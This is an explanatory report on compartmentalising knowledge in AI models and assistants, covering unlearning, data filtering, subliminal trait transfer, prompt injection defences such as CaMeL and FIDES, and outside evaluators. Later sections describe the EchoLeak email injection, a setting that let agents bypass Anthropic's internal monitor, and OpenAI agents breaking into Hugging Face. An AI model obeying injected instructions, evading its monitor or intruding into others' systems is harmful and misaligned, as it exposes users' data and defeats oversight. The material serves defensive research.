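Compartments work because the people in one have not read the files of another. An ordinary AI model has no built-in compartments, because it trains on all its data together. It is like an employee who has read every file in the company, which is the situation the Brewer-Nash rule exists to prevent. The weights that help a model explain how a vaccine works may also help it explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

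Mixture-of-experts models appear to have compartments. Each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. If one group of experts handled only biology, a developer could remove biology by deleting that group. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tests whether such groups exist in Command A+, a large model, by switching off the experts associated with each of six languages or skills. Only the Arabic experts qualified as a module under the stricter of the paper's two rules. Without them, the model lost its Arabic and little else. Spanish and mathematics passed only the looser rule, and computer code narrowly failed it.

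A developer who wants a boundary therefore has to create one. It can suppress the knowledge after training, leave it out of the training data, or steer it during training into parts of the model that can be deleted later.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, so a cleverly worded request may extract it. Unlearning goes further and changes the weights so that the model does badly on a chosen subject. One leading method, RMU, trains the model to produce random internal activity when it processes text on that subject and to respond to other text as before.

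An unlearned model can seem to know nothing about a subject when tested, but the knowledge often returns after modest further training. Researchers measure this by teaching the model the subject again and recording how much text it needs to match an ordinary model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology, using models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They counted the text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

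| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to chosen parameters, then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

The unlearned model needed only about a seventh as much text as the best of the others, which suggests that it still had most of its knowledge of biology.

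The problem seems to get worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model unlearned with RMU recovered the knowledge after retraining on one thirteenth of the text that their best filtered model needed. Before retraining, the unlearned model had done worse on medical text than the filtered one, so a test at that point would have wrongly ranked unlearning as the better method.

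Further training can undo this kind of protection even when it is unrelated to the forbidden subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it. A business that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

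O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which unlearning mostly alters the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, the ones that retraining restores most easily. The paper's own method alters weaker patterns instead, and less knowledge came back in its tests. But *BLADE* (2026), another new method, made a model forget one set of test facts almost completely, and the model still recovered some of them when BLADE's developers retrained it on those facts.

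How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Customers of a closed model can retrain it only if the developer offers fine-tuning, and the developer can also run software that checks their questions and the model's answers. For a closed model, unlearning is therefore one of several obstacles, but someone who steals the weights avoids the others.

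### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learns dangerous biology is harder to tamper with. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the training data for only some of them.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms taken from papers on risky biology and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared about 91 percent of documents. The second used a small language model, trained on examples that experts had labeled, to select which of the remaining documents to discard. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the first had flagged, about 8 or 9 percent of documents.

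To test whether the filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this set, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model considers each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

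The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. But they had trained the models only until the unfiltered one got half of the public biology questions right, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would weaken the unrelated skills of a much stronger model.

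Filtering did not stop models from doing well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A developer that relies on filtering therefore also has to control which documents the model can retrieve. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. They had less success with training the models on false biology meant to displace accurate knowledge. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

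A filter also misses some hazardous text and discards some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues point out that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Filtering training data in smaller pieces wastes less of it. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Models can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A document filter has to discard the whole page to remove such a phrase, while a token filter can keep the rest. The token filter must use context, though, to distinguish "virus" the disease from "virus" the computer program.

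Rathi and Radford tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of biology. Filtering documents from the training data made their largest model as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. Filtering tokens was equivalent to using more than 7,000 times less. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model, apparently because it could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text.

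Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers already do some filtering for safety. But O'Brien and colleagues write that, as of August 2025, none of the developers that had mentioned filtering out harmful content had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

A filtered model has the same gaps for every user. A company that wants to offer virology knowledge to vaccine researchers but withhold it from the public would have to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the largest scale. With knowledge localization, it could instead train one model and store the virology knowledge in a part that can be switched off.

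*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general way to isolate knowledge inside a model. Developers normally compute a gradient for each training example, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks part of that gradient based on the example's content, so the example changes only chosen parameters.

Selective gradient masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, divides the parameters into a small group *F*, which the developer will later delete, and a large group *R*, which it will keep. With *L* for the error on an example and *η* for the size of each training step, ordinary training makes two changes:

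*F* ← *F* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*F* and *R* ← *R* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*R*.

For an example marked as biology, the method replaces the second gradient with zero:

*F* ← *F* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*F* and *R* ← *R*.

The model still uses all its parameters to process the example, but the software updates only *F*. For examples marked as safe, the software temporarily sets *F* to zero, so that *R* learns to work without it. Examples without a clear label update both groups as usual. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets *F* to zero.

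This method helps most when labels are wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. With gradient masking, a missed article can change *R* as well as *F*, but most of the learning still goes into *F*. Once *F* has specialized in biology, it responds strongly to any biology text, so unlabeled biology text also changes *F* the most. The researchers call this absorption.

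Shilov and colleagues measured the remaining leak by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unmarked, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted *F*, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leak was therefore

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

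A filter that missed the same text would have a leak of 100 percent by definition. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards. The 0.7 percent leak is also an average over a whole language. That may be harmless for Spanish, but a leak of the same size could matter if it included one crucial laboratory step.

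In models trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more medicine and chemistry than the stricter one. It also slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 percent of the training compute. Shilov and colleagues expect that their models, like filtered ones, could still use dangerous knowledge supplied in a prompt.

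Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. The developer could then apply a need-to-know rule by giving each group of users a version with only the modules its work requires.

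With complete labels, the modular model worked about as well as separately trained filtered models. The researchers then removed half the labels and compared each model's knowledge of the forbidden subjects with that of an ordinary model at different points in its training. The filtered model matched the ordinary model at 85 percent of the way through training, so filtering had kept out very little of the knowledge. The modular model matched it at 60 percent, so it kept out much more, but far from all of it. Some of the remaining ability is general command of language, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

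Roland and colleagues repeated the fully labeled test on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the modules performed about as well as filtering at every size. They don't know whether this would hold in the largest models, or whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would weaken the separation. Some subjects may also overlap too much for any method to separate them.

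Later experiments used larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports tests on models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning, though it targets unwanted behaviors rather than dangerous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from finished mixture-of-experts models, including Google's Gemma 4, and tries to move hazardous knowledge into added experts that a developer can delete. In one early-stage test on Intern-S2, deleting those experts lowered the model's score by 15.1 points on hazardous-biology questions and by 1 point on general knowledge. The model still answered 64.3 percent of the hazardous-biology questions correctly, so a great deal of the knowledge was evidently elsewhere in the model.

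### Separate modules for separate data owners

Developers can also separate knowledge by who owns the data instead of by subject. A hospital and a publisher, for example, might both want to improve a shared model without handing over their data. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model for this situation. Each owner trains an expert on its own premises, and the developer joins the experts to a public one without further joint training. Anyone running the model can leave out an owner's expert, for example because a license has expired.

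FlexOlmo's developers tested it on public data and seven specialized collections that imitated private ones. Adding the separately trained experts improved on the public expert by 41 percent on average, and the combined model beat earlier merging methods by 10.1 percent. Even with its experts trained separately, it also did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained with the same computing power and no restrictions on its data.

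Of these methods, this one comes closest to a need-to-know compartment, because the other experts never train on the owner's data. But leaving out the hospital's expert removes only what the model learned from the hospital's data, not the same facts learned from public journals. The owner also has to share the trained expert, whose weights may reveal something about its training data.

The experts must also learn to work together without access to each other's data. *MetaMoE* (2026) uses substitute data for this purpose, chosen to resemble each owner's private data. The substitutes helped the router choose the right expert, but experts trained only on substitutes were much less accurate than those trained on the private data.

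### Inferring a fact that nobody stated

A model might infer a dangerous fact from harmless statements, even if a perfect filter removed every dangerous one. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests this with geography. The researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about each one's distance and direction from other cities. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometers away so that no single statement would reveal much.

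GPT-3.5 was trained on statements that gave only distances and directions between an unnamed city and other places. A person with a map could usually locate the city from three of the distances, but the model had to infer it during training, without writing anything down. When asked afterwards to name the city, it was right 56 percent of the time. It could often pick out a typical local food as well, although the training statements never mentioned food.

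In another test, the models were trained on the results of individual coin flips. Telling with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time required combining at least 122 flips. The models' answers pointed to the correct coin in 22 of 24 training runs with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

The ability was unreliable. The models could define simple functions such as *x* + 14 after seeing only examples of inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed ones. The training data was also unusually helpful, since it contained thousands of relevant statements and nothing distracting. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on,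 so the much stronger models of 2026 may be better still.

For now, the results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that filtering can work despite this problem, since the paper's filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. But those models were fairly small, and the filter removed whole documents on related topics, which probably removed many of the hints too. A narrow filter that deleted only the dangerous sentences would leave more hints for a capable model to use.

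Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risk-takers, although nobody had told them they were.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The hints in these examples are related to the secret. Subliminal learning, the effect in which a model picked up a love of cats from another model's number sequences, works even when the data has nothing to do with the trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the version of the research published in *Nature*, reports that a student model named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before training on an owl-loving teacher's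 numbers and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure computer code, a kind of training known to make a model behave badly in other ways. They then had it produce numbers and removed 34 with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. The figure was about 8 percent for students trained on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless-looking ones.

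Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified version, the teacher and the student start with identical parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change *Δ*ₜ. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the output for that input responds to small changes in the parameters. The two outputs differ by about *JΔ*ₜ, and one training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference changes the student by

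*Δ*ₛ = *η Jᵀ J Δ*ₜ.

The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

*Δ*ₜ · *Δ*ₛ = *η* |*J Δ*ₜ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start with different parameters, each has its own *J*, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee doesn't hold. The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect.

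The experiments mostly fit this account. Traits generally did not pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters. Putting the teacher's numbers in the student's prompt, without training on them, also had no effect. If the numbers had contained a hidden message that models in general could read, the traits should have passed in both cases.

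Replications in 2026 confirmed the effect but found that it varied by model and by preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it in the Chinese model Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma, but hardly at all in the French model Ministral. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump in 0.06 percent of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in 78 percent after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favor Trump. Some animals became less popular after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favor them. Single-digit numbers carried more of the signal than three-digit ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

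Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. They also found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. In the models that did show it, the effect was strongest when the addition that LoRA trains was of moderate size. Their results don't contradict the theorem, which allows the pull towards the teacher to be too weak to notice. Other researchers can no longer repeat the tests on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used.

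*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why some traits pass and others don't. A preference for an animal can correspond to one direction in a model's internal activity, and researchers can add that direction to see whether the model starts to favor the animal. When adding it did not produce the preference, as with raccoons and giraffes, number sequences did not transmit the preference either. The directions also fitted the model they came from better than other models, which would explain why traits seldom cross between models.

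Other work suggests that ordinary text carries traits better than numbers do. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed in all eight new kinds of task it tried. In summaries, a preference for whales passed almost every time, but one for giraffes never did. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) found that two of five preferences passed strongly through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences. Even the barrier between different models may be weaker with such data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) both cite recent evidence that traits can cross it when training text covers a wide range of subjects or uses natural language.

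Because screening the text may not reveal such a trait, Cloud and colleagues recommend that developers track which model produced their training data. Inspecting the trained model may also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. Some of those traits did not show up in the pictures an image generator made with the student's help, so testing the pictures would have missed them.

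The same research is relevant to a proposal for making unlearning permanent. A developer could suppress knowledge in one model, then train a new model from scratch to imitate it, hoping the copy would learn only what the first model still shows. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which such a copy matched a model trained only on harmless data. Cloud and colleagues warn that this might fail if the copy starts from the same or a similar base model, because traits the first model no longer displays could still pass to the copy.

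## Assistants that search across an organization's permissions

Removing knowledge from a model's weights does not stop the model from using documents it reads while answering a question. Many companies now give their staff an assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, that looks up answers in the company's files, emails and chats. It can find a three-year-old contract in seconds, and a memo about planned layoffs just as quickly if nobody has restricted access to it.

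### From question to answer

A typical assistant first splits the company's documents into short passages and indexes them. When an employee asks a question, it searches the index for relevant passages and discards any from files that the employee does not have permission to open. It then gives the model the question and the remaining passages, and the model writes an answer.

The barrier is the filter that discards passages, and it works only as well as the permissions it relies on. If somebody once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, the filter lets it through. If the index holds an old copy of the permissions, an employee who lost access to a file this morning may still get passages from it this afternoon. Some companies also add sensitivity labels that are supposed to keep the assistant from using a document even for people who may open it. This fails if the author mislabels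 the document or the software ignores the label.

Many assistants also save notes from earlier conversations. If several people share this memory, a note about a restricted file can reach somebody who can't open the file, because the note doesn't automatically inherit the file's permissions.

The model receives the employee's instructions and the documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An outsider can therefore send an email containing commands that the assistant may obey. This attack is called prompt injection.

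Finally, the answer can reveal a secret that no single passage contains. Suppose an employee is allowed to see the finance director's calendar, the visitor log and the list of project code names. The assistant might combine these sources, find that the director keeps meeting lawyers for the same competitor, and infer that a merger is coming. A permission filter can't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to read every source.

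### Secrets that were only hard to find

Before companies had such assistants, a file shared too widely often stayed secret because nobody came across it. If a company has 100,000 files that all staff can open, and 50 of them are sensitive, an employee who opens 20 at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a sensitive one. A keyword search improves the odds, but the employee has to guess the right words. An assistant that searches by meaning can find a memo about "Project Heron" when somebody asks whether the company plans to buy a competitor.

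Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with broad access to a company's code, might show compartmentalized information to people not authorized to see it. Security staff at leading AI companies told them this was a growing concern. The OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder allegedly used such a tool, so curious or malicious employees may already be using assistants to get such information.

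A company can use the same ability to find its own mistakes. Its security team can log in with an ordinary employee's permissions and ask about salaries, lawsuits and mergers. The team can also approximate a test for noninterference by asking the same questions from one side of a barrier with and without a fictitious document planted on the other. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the team would have to repeat each question many times before attributing a difference to a leak.

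### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft discovered on January 21, 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labelled confidential. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* reports that this happened even where companies had set up data loss prevention, software rules meant to keep labelled material away from automated tools. Microsoft blamed an error in its code that let Copilot pick up labelled items from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. It began rolling out a fix in early February and contacted some affected users to check that the fix worked, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries*.

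TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, but adds that sent messages presumably include the emails they reply to. Microsoft did not disclose how many organizations the fault affected.

Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorized to see. If so, the harm was probably small, since users mostly got summaries of emails they had written themselves. But the labels were supposed to keep those emails away from the assistant, and they failed even at companies that had set them up correctly. A customer could have found the fault only by testing the assistant with a labelled email, because the settings themselves were correct.

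The other case, EchoLeak, involved an outside attacker. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single crafted email could make Copilot send out a company's data without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack combined several weaknesses to get past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its protections against suspicious links. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

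A correct permission filter would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack only required Copilot to read data the victim was allowed to read. The attacker in effect used the victim's permissions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but a useful assistant often needs them all.

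### Behind a law firm's screens

Law firms have to make sure that an assistant respects their ethical walls. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association warned that a tool that learns from what lawyers type into it could reveal one client's information to lawyers in the same firm who are supposed to be walled off from it. The opinion requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts the client's information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

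An assistant can look up documents without being trained on them. The firm can leave its files in its document system and have the assistant check that system's access lists for every question. A lawyer who asks about a case they are screened from then gets nothing from its files. The firm must also apply the screen to saved conversations, summaries and shared memory, since these can contain the same secrets. Refusals must be worded carefully too, because telling the lawyer that 12 documents about a company were withheld would reveal that the firm has a case involving that company.

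Some lawyers may legitimately read the files of two competing clients and could mix them up. To prevent this, a firm could apply the Brewer-Nash rule to each conversation. Once the assistant has used Bank A's files, the software would block Bank B's until the lawyer starts a new conversation with an empty memory.

### Labels that travel with the data

A permission filter controls which data enters the model's input but not what happens to that data afterwards. This matters more when the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can also take actions such as sending emails. Information-flow control labels data, copies each label to anything the agent makes from the data, and blocks actions that would break the rules for that label.

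CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. The main model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted documents. A second model reads the documents but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that this division alone leaves a gap. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. A hostile sentence in the notes could trick the second model into returning an attacker's address, and the main model would send the document there.

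CaMeL's main model therefore writes its plan as a short computer program before any model reads the notes. Software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program tries to send the email, this record shows that the address came from the untrusted notes. The software allows the email if the address is on a list the user trusts, and otherwise asks the user. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start clicking yes without reading them.

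FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent plan step by step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data one label for who may read it and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. Suppose Maya asks an agent to summarize two files about a merger and email the summary to her manager, Leo. Maya, Leo and Ines may read the first file, and Maya, Leo and Omar may read the second. With *S* for a file's permitted readers, the summary's readers are

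*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ = {Maya, Leo, Ines} ∩ {Maya, Leo, Omar} = {Maya, Leo}.

If the files come from an untrusted source, FIDES stores their text under variable names, and the main model sees only the names. It asks a second model without tools to write the summary, which also goes into a variable. Before the agent sends the email, the software checks that its recipients, *R*, are all permitted readers:

*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

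Leo is a permitted reader, so the email goes out. If one of the files contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to an outsider, that instruction can reach the second model. The second model can then spoil the summary, but it can't send anything. If the main model opened the variable and obeyed the instruction, the software would still block the email, because the outsider is not a permitted reader. A separate rule can forbid any important action that untrusted text may have influenced.

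The reader check would also stop Maya from sending the summary to an outside lawyer on purpose. A company could instead keep only the rule about untrusted text. An email to the lawyer would then go out if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision to send it, on the assumption that Maya meant to send it.

### What the labels guarantee

FIDES guarantees that secret data does not flow directly to anyone its label excludes, but it does not guarantee noninterference, the stronger property that secret data has no effect on what those people can observe. If the agent books a flight only when a confidential email approves a deal, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the email. Preventing this would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The guarantee also does not cover clues from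 timing and packet sizes, which McDonald and Bar Or exploited.

CaMeL has no comparable proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies leaks in how CaMeL tracks secrets. In a simplified example, a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the account balance is below some amount. If the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. The agent can then send the mark to anyone, revealing that the balance is high.

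The other leak is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. CaMeL starts again when a policy blocks an attempt, and whether the policy blocks it can depend on the secret. By repeating this, an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference that still allows leaks through whether a program finishes. In their tests, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

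All these systems depend on correct labels. If a sensitive file's label allows everyone to read it, the software lets the agent send it to anyone. Even correct labels don't stop an agent from combining individually harmless files into something sensitive. When the agent combines a calendar and a visitor log that all staff may read, the result gets a label that lets all staff read it, even if it reveals a merger.

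### How much work the agents still finish

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack, with attackers' instructions planted in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a November 2026 paper, repeats CaMeL's headline result on AgentDojo, but later tests did not match that result. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) ran it on the Slack tasks with four recent models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy in a different system.

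| Design | Source of the result | Tasks completed with the protection | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | 77% | 84% for an unprotected agent |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 30% | 61% for SecureClaw, a rival design |
| CaMeL, Slack tasks only | Zhou and colleagues | 19–29% | 62–81% for CaMeL with its policies off |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 50% | 84% for an unprotected agent |
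| FIDES's policy | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 33% | 84% with only AgentDojo's own defense |

The tests used different models, policies and adaptations, so the rows are not directly comparable. But every later test of CaMeL shows a much larger drop in task completion than the headline result. Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. In many of these failures, CaMeL applied its rules correctly. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill according to instructions in a file, and the software can't distinguish that from an attack.

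In return, the protection works very well against the benchmark's attacks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent and none with FIDES's policy checks turned on. In the SecureClaw test, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

Newer models have weakened the case for this tradeoff. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 Slack attacks in the benchmark, even without policies. But a determined attacker can adapt, and OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past the defenses of GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by forcing the part of the agent that read hostile text to obey it. Up to 42 percent of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with the policies of their own system, ELBA. However, the agents completed only 40 to 48 percent of their tasks with ELBA's policies, compared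 with 67 to 76 percent without policies.

A company doesn't have to abandon every task that the software blocks. It can let the agent take the actions its policies allow and ask a person to approve the rest, which requires fewer approval requests than asking about every action. *APPA* (2026) instead has software search for a permitted way to continue after a block.

Agents that type commands directly into a computer need similar controls. In March 2026, a fault in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made it check only the first of several chained commands against its list of forbidden ones. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks labels through the commands. In one set of tests, this tracking made agents take 25 percent longer on office tasks and 34 percent longer on programming tasks.

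### Several agents working together

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, so a secret can spread through the messages between them. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called multi-CaMeL, which sends data from tools and trusted instructions through separate channels so that one agent's data can't act as another's instructions.

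Labels also spread between agents. If an agent that has read a secret passes its work to another agent, cautious software labels everything the second agent does next as sensitive. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with thousands of artificial tasks in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They measured the share of steps labeled sensitive to estimate how much useful work the software might block. They did not test whether real agents leak secrets.

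The labels spread least when agents could message each other directly. With five working agents and four sensitive steps out of 20, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of sensitive steps by about 5 percentage points. Like a manager above the wall, the coordinator handles every agent's secrets, and it passes on the label with each message.

Using more agents also limited the spread, but it gives a company more connections to watch. If *n* agents can all contact each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 connections, or 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too. Even in the best arrangement, some harmless steps ended up with sensitive labels, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to remove labels.

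## Outside inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about information barriers inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that training software had graded a model's reasoning by mistake. Outsiders who could only send questions to the finished models could hardly have discovered this. They also can't see who belongs to a compartment.

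In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. The evaluators get access similar to an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in the company's offices.

### The first two inspections

In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitor. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that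 left some agents' calls to other agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

The second inspection came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, four more than they had first planned. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to read that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

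### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says they have nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the same account).

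Anthropic describes these redactions as narrow. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting a company remove material that was legally privileged, commercially sensitive, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot, including most details of how a company trains its models.

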